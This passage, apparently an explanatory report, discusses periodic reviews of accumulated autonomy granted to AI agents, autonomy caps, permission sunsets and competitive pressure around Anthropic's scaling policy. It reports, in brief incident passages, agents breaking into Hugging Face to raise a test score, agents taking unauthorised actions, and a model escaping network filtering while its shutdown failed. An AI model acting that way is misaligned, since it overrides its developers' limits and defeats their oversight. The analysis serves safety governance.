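# Reviews of accumulated AI autonomy: one developer alone or the whole industry

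## What a cumulative autonomy review is, and why competition bears on it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or calling on other software. Its developer decides how much of this it may do without human approval, and usually makes that decision many times. A developer might first let its coding agent run commands on a test machine without asking. Some months later it might let the agent merge finished code into the company's main codebase, and later still let it start other agents and hand work to them. Each step is an autonomy increment, which is a separately approved expansion of what an AI system may do without human approval.

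A cumulative autonomy review is a periodic review of all the increases in autonomy a developer has granted its AI systems since a fixed starting point. Reviewers ask whether the company would accept the total increase if someone proposed it today as a single step. The idea matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, because they use agents to build their next models. As of December 2026, no developer appears to run a review under this name. Most of the relevant writing is about related subjects, such as permissions for individual agents, voluntary safety commitments and the pace of AI development, so applying it to autonomy reviews takes some inference.

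### How much developers already delegate

Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, describes its own increments in *When AI builds itself*. Its staff began by copying snippets from a chatbot into their text editors. Agents then learned to write and edit whole files, and they now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

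Authorship of code is a loose guide to autonomy, since a person may still have directed and checked every line an AI wrote. A newer figure measures autonomy more closely. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that as of August Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work and is fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

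The scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that at the level just below full autonomy, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how staff and agents carried them out, and had a separate Claude model assign the levels. The figure rests on a Claude model's judgement of Claude's work, though a rise from 1% to 26% in five months is probably too large to be an artefact of grading. It measures who does the work, but Anthropic's published measures do not include a count of what agents may do without asking.

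### Why separate approvals can miss the total

In the coding agent example, when the company lets the agent run commands, the people who approve it may reason that a human still reads every change before it reaches the main codebase. When the company later lets the agent merge code, they may reason that a human set the task and is following it. Neither assumption holds once agents can start other agents. Each approval is reasonable when it is made, but a later one removes a safeguard that an earlier one depended on, and nobody revisits the earlier decision.

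*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents while they work, describes the same problem in general terms. An agent may be capable of an action and have legitimate access to everything it needs, even though the current evidence, conditions or policy no longer justify letting it act. The proposal calls for an agent's authority to be reduced as well as expanded as these change.

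There is some evidence that permissions remain in place after the reasons for them have gone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and agents, and classes 44 of them as "overextension of delegated authority", meaning that a grant remains available after its original conditions have changed and nobody renews, narrows or revokes it. In 28 of the 44, agents carried earlier access or authority into later activities outside the original scope. These are users' grants to agents, however, and a developer's release decisions involve more people. The count also doesn't measure how common the failure is in ordinary use. But in both settings, a permission can come to cover more without anyone making a new decision.

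Permissions can also combine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent that has it. The second agent takes the request as a legitimate instruction.

Checking each action individually does not remove the difficulty. Anthropic screens every action before its agents carry it out. Reuters reported that the screen blocked about one in 47,000 actions, out of more than a billion decisions in August. That works out to over 21,000 blocked actions in the month. The screen can stop a bad action, but it doesn't determine whether the company should have allowed that whole class of actions.

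### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, and the total assumes that risks simply add. Suppose a developer approves a release if it adds at most 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious unsupervised error. It ships twelve monthly releases, and all of them pass because each adds only 0.8 points. By the end of the year, the developer has added 9.6 points, nearly ten times the limit for a single release.

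Re-baselining means comparing today's system with a fixed earlier state rather than with the last release. If reviewers compare December's system with the one that existed before the January release, they see the full 9.6-point increase in one comparison. An autonomy cap, also called an autonomy budget, limits the total autonomy granted, so a new grant must wait or replace an old one. With a cap of 5 points, the first six releases fit, at 4.8 points, but the cap blocks the seventh, which would bring the total to 5.6. A feature sunset is an expiry date on a granted permission, which lapses unless someone renews it. If every permission lasts six months and nobody renews any, January's permission lapses when July's begins. From then on, six permissions are in force at a time and the total stays at 4.8.

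| After release | Separate approvals only | Cap of 5 points | Six-month sunset, no renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (January) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 (June) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 7 (July) | 5.6 | 4.8 (release stopped) | 4.8 (January's permission lapses) |
| 12 (December) | 9.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The cap and the sunset produce the same figure but quite different products. The cap leaves the developer with its six oldest permissions, unless it swaps some, while the sunset leaves it with the six newest. Re-baselining does not by itself lower the figure, since the developer may review the 9.6 and accept it.

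The sunset also depends on staff being willing to let permissions lapse. If they renew each one as it falls due, the total climbs back to 9.6. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that reviewers in general need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and that routine approval without real scrutiny gives little protection.

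If the twelve risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.992¹², or about 9.2%, which is close to the 9.6% found by adding them. The true total could be well over 9.6% if permissions combine in the way described above, or lower if several of them expose the same weakness.

A harder problem is that nobody can measure 0.8 of a percentage point of this kind of risk, so a working cap would have to count something observable. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role when working with an agent, and suggests autonomy certificates based on them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists things that companies could disclose about automated research, including the scale and sophistication of the tasks they delegate to AI and how often people review or intervene in each type of task. The levels or the disclosures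 could supply the unit for a budget, although neither source proposes one.

### What each mechanism asks of a developer

Re-baselining takes staff time, because somebody has to record every permission and the reasons for it, preserve a description of the starting state, and assess today's system against it. It doesn't have to delay any features. A cap does delay them. In the illustration, July's release waits until the developer gives something else up. A sunset takes features away from people who already use them, which becomes harder the more they rely on them.

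*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a set of recommendations that grew out of a workshop of 20 experts. It treats agents as automating most of a developer's research and engineering once doing without them would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. By that definition, a developer past this point would suffer a loss of that size if it let all its agents' permissions lapse together. Its managers would be under great pressure to renew almost everything, which suggests that expiry dates are easier to introduce early.

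Some parts of such a review already exist. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, contains a fixed baseline, though for the pace of progress and not for permissions. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, one of the RSP's thresholds applies when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, if AI is plausibly the cause. The baseline is fixed because a comparison with the previous quarter could miss an acceleration that builds up slowly. Anthropic also assesses the overall risk from its models in recurring Risk Reports. METR, an independent evaluator, examined part of one in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a smaller version of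 the sunset: in high-stakes fields, an agent should receive access only when it needs it and only for as long as the immediate task lasts.

### Why rivals matter

A developer that limits what its agents may do gives up some speed, and recent evidence suggests that the loss is considerable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. The estimate covers AI's contribution as a whole, so it does not show how much of the gain would remain if people approved more of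 the steps, which a developer considering a cap would want to know. Anthropic does report, however, that code review by people has become a bottleneck as agents produce more code.

Developers face what economists call a collective action problem. Each gains from letting its agents do more, because it ships sooner and wins customers, while others bear part of the harm from a serious accident. A company that holds back alone bears all the losses from its restraint, and the danger from its rivals' systems remains. So each may keep widening its agents' permissions, even if all of them would prefer that everyone went more slowly. The best-known example of such a problem in game theory is the prisoner's dilemma.

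Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had petitioned the US government to back an international framework for pacing. Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories said no single lab could slow down because of "intense competitive pressure". Clymer and colleagues warn that the same pressure may drive companies to delegate most of their software research to AI agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published its figures on delegation and said it expected them to change if developers coordinated on pacing.

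The petition's argument applies only partly to autonomy reviews. The signatories were discussing a slowdown of frontier development, which would hold a developer back far more than a periodic audit of permissions. Re-baselining alone gives rivals almost no advantage. Caps and sunsets do give rivals an advantage, and the more they constrain a developer, the closer they come to the slowdown that the signatories think no lab can risk alone. A developer also bears some of the harm from its own accidents, through repairs and lost trust, so it has a selfish reason for some restraint whatever others do.

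There are four broad answers to the problem. A developer can make a unilateral commitment, which it keeps whatever its rivals do. It needs no information about them, only a willingness to accept any resulting disadvantage. It can instead make a competitor-contingent commitment, which applies only if rivals do the same or the developer has a clear lead. Anthropic takes this approach to a general slowdown, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It thinks one lab could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change who is in front.

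Developers can also reach a voluntary agreement, for example on a common standard for reviews, and rely on one another to keep it. Or a legislature can require reviews from every developer in its jurisdiction. Voluntary agreements and legislation can work together. IFP would keep the sharing of data on research automation voluntary, but asks Congress to require transparency about how companies manage its risks. It also wants any near-term policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious labs and countries. IFP thinks national law is limited here because rules that bind only American companies may put them behind Chinese ones.

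## The case that one developer can adopt reviews alone

People who favour one developer committing to autonomy reviews first argue that its rivals will follow, because a visible good practice puts pressure on them to match it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top", and Anthropic's strategy rests on it. The argument is a reply to the obvious worry that the developer will lose ground while its rivals carry on as before.

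### How a practice could spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applies the argument to safety practices in general. In this version, a developer builds carefully and publishes what it learns, so other companies can adopt its technical methods without inventing them. Good researchers prefer to work at a company with responsible practices, and the companies that fail to hire them notice. Customers and journalists sometimes favor such a company too, and rivals begin to match its practices. Published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the whole industry.

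Amodei goes into most detail about hiring. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for a particular practice. When candidates accept an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. After a few do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

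Amodei does not discuss autonomy reviews, but the argument might apply to them as follows. A developer publishes a list of what its agents may do without human approval, along with the starting point it measures from and the results of its first review. If it also worked out a unit for counting autonomy, it would spare its rivals most of the effort. Engineers with offers from both the developer and a rival could ask the rival why it has no such list, and legislators who later wanted to require reviews could start from one that already worked. The saved effort is probably the strongest part of the case, because it makes a review less work even for a company that cares little about its reputation.

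The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the argument for it. Amodei relies on his own experience of hiring, names neither the practices nor the companies, and is defending his own firm's strategy. One recent case fits his account. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access), whether or not other companies did the same. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. But advocating these steps falls short of adopting them, and the accord's drafters may have had reasons other than Anthropic's example.

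Amodei also concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A race to the top works best for the leading company, because it has more influence on the others, but a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still influence others to some extent. He admits to many mistakes in handling this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the approach overall.

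### Risk Reports as the nearest working example

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest existing example of a developer reviewing accumulated AI autonomy on its own. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, the company publishes a report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

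A report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through sabotage by a misaligned system or the automation of research. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

That minimum may cover little at present, since by Anthropic's own measure Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any of the company's AI research in August. The policy does not tie its wording to that measure, but if the two correspond, an unreleased model could lead a large share of the research without triggering the automatic rule. Anthropic would then decide whether to include the model by judging the risk.

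Anthropic sets out the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work. It then estimates the remaining risk, gives an overall assessment, and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if rivals' systems already pose similar risk.

In the reports, Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases since the previous report in which its safeguards changed or lapsed, and how this affected the overall risk. It must revisit decisions to deploy models internally between reports, explaining how it made them and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This is very close to the purpose of a cumulative review, because it re-examines decisions the company has already made.

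However, the policy's rules for Risk Reports include no cap on autonomy, no expiry date for permissions and no fixed baseline for comparing them. Anthropic could add any of these to a particular report but has not committed to doing so. The look-back at safeguards covers only the period since the previous report. If the developer in the earlier example reported in June and December, each report would describe 4.8 points of added risk, and neither would have to include the year's total of 9.6.

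December's report would still have to assess the total risk, but such estimates are rough. A list of everything that has changed since a fixed date would give reviewers something more concrete to examine.

The reports are also organised by model, whereas a cumulative autonomy review would be organised by permission. If Anthropic let a model it had already assessed start merging code without approval, the change would belong in the next report if the company considered the loss of the human check a noteworthy change in its safeguards. Otherwise the report could omit it, because the policy does not call for a list of permissions. Anthropic does plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse them. Reviewers could use these records of what agents did to work out much of what the company had let them do.

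Anthropic lists Risk Reports among the things it expects to do regardless of what other companies do. It separately recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those alone. The reports are therefore reasonable evidence that one developer can adopt periodic review alone. They are weaker evidence about caps and sunsets, because a developer gives up far less by explaining a risk than by withdrawing a permission, and because Anthropic has required the reports only since February 2026.

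### What developers have already given up alone

Developers have also made larger sacrifices on their own. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stopped or delayed some of their most important work without an agreement that other developers would do the same.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, on its latest models intended for release. The company also stopped frontier-model research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet,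 and checked each one before letting it resume.

Anthropic disclosed similar steps about two weeks later, after its own agents took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

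OpenAI paused training again after September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and planned a fresh run. In a statement on November 30, the company said it had paused "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

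On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had gone public on November 19, 11 days before the announcement, after raising a record $81 billion. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

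*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes a further, experimental measure. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped or delayed | For how long | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold | OpenAI |
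| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; longer for some | Axios |
| From September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it had validated its fixes and done more adversarial testing | TechSpot |
| From November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, into January | Lotz |
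| Announced in November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | Lotz |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But it is hard for outsiders to tell how much Anthropic really loses by pausing. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

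The 14-day wait is the measure most like an autonomy review, because it restricts what a new model may do inside the company. A developer that trained four such models in a year would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for a total of eight weeks, though staff could keep using the previous one. The wait would be a good time for a cumulative review, but Amodei presents it as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

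It is less clear that these actions show a race to the top. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, thought the two companies appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Anthropic seems to have imitated OpenAI somewhat, since it disclosed a pause and brought in METR to investigate soon after OpenAI did both. A simpler explanation for the summer pauses is that each company had just had accidents of its own. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that a developer will accept a delay without an accident forcing it to, although no rival has yet clearly matched it.

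Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the frontier instead of ad hoc decisions. A scheduled review would at least be predictable, because its date would not depend on an accident.

OpenAI's September pause also suggests a selfish reason to review. The company lost a training run and an unknown amount of time, and a developer may avoid such losses if it finds out sooner that its safeguards don't work. But the trouble came from a gap in a filter and a broken shutdown, and OpenAI had never approved the model's contact with the chatbot. A review of permissions would have helped only if reviewers had also tested the safeguards those permissions relied on.

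### Does racing to lead spoil the example?

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety. He argues that its rivals then join both races. He thinks this might be worthwhile if the safety standards at the top were high enough, but he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate". Since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place, Mowshowitz sees little need to race for first.

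Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry about the hiring mechanism. A candidate who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, because the company looks for cultural fit. Other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices. He still thinks the effects are usually good. For autonomy reviews, the risk is that a rival adopts them to attract staff and drops them when it finds that few applicants ask about them.

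A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends staying near the front. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when a careful company moves quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This calculation treats both figures as fixed, but Mowshowitz complains that the careful company's speed makes everyone else hurry. If the extra competition cut the 80% to 55%, and the field would have stayed at 60% without it, the careful company would have done better to hold back. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the disagreement is largely about how much one company's speed affects the others.

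The objection is more damaging to Anthropic's overall strategy than to the narrower proposal that a developer should start reviewing its agents' permissions. A company already at the frontier can start these reviews without speeding up. It would run into Mowshowitz's problem if it used the reviews to justify granting permissions faster, because its rivals might then copy the faster grants along with the reviews. A strict autonomy cap, on the other hand, could make the leader lose its lead, and on Amodei's account its example would then have less influence, though still some.

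### Do only cheap practices spread?

Recruits and customers can reward a practice only if they can see it, and rivals are more likely to match it if doing so puts them at little disadvantage. A published review meets both conditions. A cap often doesn't, because customers may notice only that a feature is missing and buy a more capable product elsewhere. If this is right, other developers could follow one company's example on re-baselining, while caps and sunsets might remain limited to the company that introduced them.

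Some evidence suggests that expensive practices can spread. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Anthropic, a close rival, built a similar system within a few months of OpenAI's, which blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape or exploit its test environment. However, both companies had just suffered embarrassing accidents, and monitoring protects the company that pays for it, whereas much of the benefit of an autonomy cap would go to other people.

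The companies' statements suggest a limit on what they will do alone. OpenAI cites the cost of its September pause while arguing for shared rules, so that cautious developers are not left behind. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic alone to giving evaluators access, but treated limits on the pace of progress as needing coordination. By November, Anthropic had delayed pretraining without that coordination, which suggests that a company can go further alone than its statements imply, at least for a few weeks at a time.

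A developer that wants to cap what its agents may do, but fears promising a cap, could make it a public goal and require itself to explain whenever it exceeds it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap already sets ambitious public goals that are not hard commitments, and the company openly grades its progress towards them. Anthropic says it will try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

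Rivals could still adopt reviews in name only, for example by listing every permission once a year and renewing them all. The first developer could make this harder by publishing how many permissions its reviewers examined and how many they narrowed or withdrew. A rival that claimed to follow its example would have to publish the same figures or explain why it had not, and recruits could see whether the rival's reviewers ever refused anything.

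## The case that a developer can bind itself only if rivals do

Anthropic's own policy is also the main evidence for the opposite view. In 2023 the company promised that, except in an extreme emergency, it would stop training more capable models if its precautions fell behind. By February 2026 it had concluded that it could promise the strictest precautions only if its rivals took them too.

The RSP ties precautions to a model's capabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about an autonomy cap. But no frontier developer has operated under a self-imposed limit for longer than Anthropic. It was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

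### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its first RSP loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the precautions required for them. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2. It committed to pause training or delay release whenever it could build a model of the next level but could not yet meet that level's precautions. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

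Autonomy alone could move a model up to ASL-3. Testers would set the model tasks that take an expert roughly two to eight hours, and count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that passed half the tasks would reach the threshold. Anthropic would repeat the tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of computing power that accounts for better algorithms. The three-month tests would catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools, which can add up without anyone training a larger model. This made them similar to a cumulative review, although they measured the model's abilities rather than how much the company let it do.

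The emergency exception was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

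### What Anthropic changed in 2024

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover ordinary rivals. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its requirements, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

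This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's systems add to what others already pose, and it conflicts with the 2023 footnote. Suppose five developers each pose the 9.6 points of risk from the earlier illustration. Each can point to its four rivals' combined 38.4 points and call its own next 0.8 points a small addition, and all five can keep doing so. Within one company, separate approvals hide the total risk, whereas across an industry every developer may know the total and still treat it as someone else's responsibility.

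Anthropic made two other changes that month for reasons unrelated to rivals. It lengthened the interval for a full reassessment from three months of accumulated improvements to six, explaining that the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that the latest tests had finished three days late and that staff had used the extra time to improve them. The stated reason is a serious one, because rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, though a sceptic could point out that the company missed a deadline by three days and then doubled the interval. A developer choosing an interval for autonomy reviews would face the same trade-off between frequent and thorough tests. If each monthly release adds 0.8 points, 2.4 points build up between quarterly reviews and 4.8 between half-yearly ones.

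Anthropic also stopped treating the two-to-eight-hour tasks as a trigger for stronger safeguards. That level of autonomy became a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require ASL-3. The company said it had originally picked the level to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and no longer believed that such abilities called for ASL-3. It added a higher threshold for models that could automate AI research, and has since redefined it several times.

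| Version | Level of autonomous ability | What Anthropic promised at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Passing half of a set of tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours | Pause unless ASL-3 precautions are ready |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | At least ASL-3 security, and probably a strong case that the model isn't pursuing harmful goals |
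| 3.0 (February 2026) | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue its own safety goals and publish Risk Reports with outside review |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that AI plausibly caused | The same |

Each step in the table had a reason, but comparing version 3.4 of the policy with version 1.0, instead of with version 3.3, shows how far the threshold moved. Anthropic would once have had to stop for a model that could do some tasks lasting up to a working day. The threshold is now a model that could replace its entire research staff, and even then Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. Some of the change reflects learning, since the company chose the first threshold when it knew little. A developer that set an autonomy cap early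 would have equally good reasons to raise it later. It should keep the original figure on record, with the reason for every increase.

Smaller revisions also had reasons unrelated to competition. In May 2025, according to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the relevant weapons risks came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees able to steal one would not change those risks much. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month. That timing doesn't discredit the reasoning, but companies are most likely to find fault with a rule when they will soon have to comply with it.

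### Why Anthropic dropped the implied pause

Until 2026 Anthropic described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. As Williams and Freund point out, this implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make such models safe enough. In version 3.0 Anthropic removed that implication and separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but it kept its existing safeguards.

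The policy gives competition as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so the argument in Version 3.0 is a forecast by a well-informed company rather than evidence from a developer that was harmed by pausing.

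In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave a broader explanation. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. Nor could it show that the risk was high, even after supporting an extensive laboratory trial, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that some precautions it had envisaged for later levels might be impossible for one company to take alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

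Competition is only part of the problem. A developer with no competitors would still struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a biological threshold, and still couldn't defend its weights against the most capable states by itself. An agreement among developers wouldn't fix the tests either. An autonomy cap would avoid some of the measurement problem if it counted permissions, because a company can know what it has allowed an agent to do even when it can't tell what the agent is capable of. The dispute would then be over how much each permission should count.

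The announcement also contains evidence that a developer can bind itself alone. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard alone, at what it called reasonable cost, and developed better filters for dangerous requests to comply. It gave up on precautions for levels it had not reached.

### The temptation not to declare a threshold crossed

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, has defended the change at greater length. He says it came mainly from flaws in the old design. He does not think risk from current models had become high, and he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. In his view, the policies were never meant to produce a voluntary pause.

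Karnofsky's argument begins with the higher safety levels, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant capabilities within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Rivals not far behind would have treated the pause as an opportunity. Outsiders would probably have considered the pause a false alarm, since Anthropic could not yet prove that its models were dangerous.

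The promise also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost and, as Karnofsky saw it, for little public benefit. He felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on people resisting that pressure. He concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable, so that people work towards it instead of looking for ways around it.

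Anthropic's log offers some support. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. The February decision fits the situation Karnofsky describes, in which a developer makes a subjective decision and one answer carries a large penalty. This doesn't show that the penalty influenced the decision, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

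OpenAI provides a partial counterexample. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, it declared that its Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its counterpart to the RSP, a Critical model needs extra safeguards even during development. OpenAI therefore accepted extra requirements while racing its rivals. However, the danger was hard to deny because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two months before. OpenAI also believed it could provide the required safeguards, so it did not face a pause of unknown length.

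An autonomy cap would create the same temptation on a smaller scale. In the earlier illustration, the five-point cap blocks the seventh release. If the scorers gave each release 0.7 points instead of 0.8, the total would be 4.9 and the seventh could go ahead. Nobody can estimate such risks to within a tenth of a point, so an optimistic score would be difficult to challenge. If rivals had similar caps, a blocked release would put the developer at less of a disadvantage, which would weaken the temptation, but each company would still gain by scoring its own permissions low. The developer could also deal with the problem alone, by giving the scoring to people who aren't responsible for meeting the release date, or by letting teams trade an old permission for a new one so that reaching the cap never stops releases completely.

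### Three promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the implied pause with commitments that depend on what its competitors do, listed in Appendix A of the RSP. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research in the last row of the table above. METR estimated in October that progress had roughly doubled. That estimate uses a different baseline, but it suggests that these two commitments may matter soon, if they don't already.

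| Scenario | Condition | What Anthropic promises | Equivalent for an autonomy cap |
|---|---|---|---|
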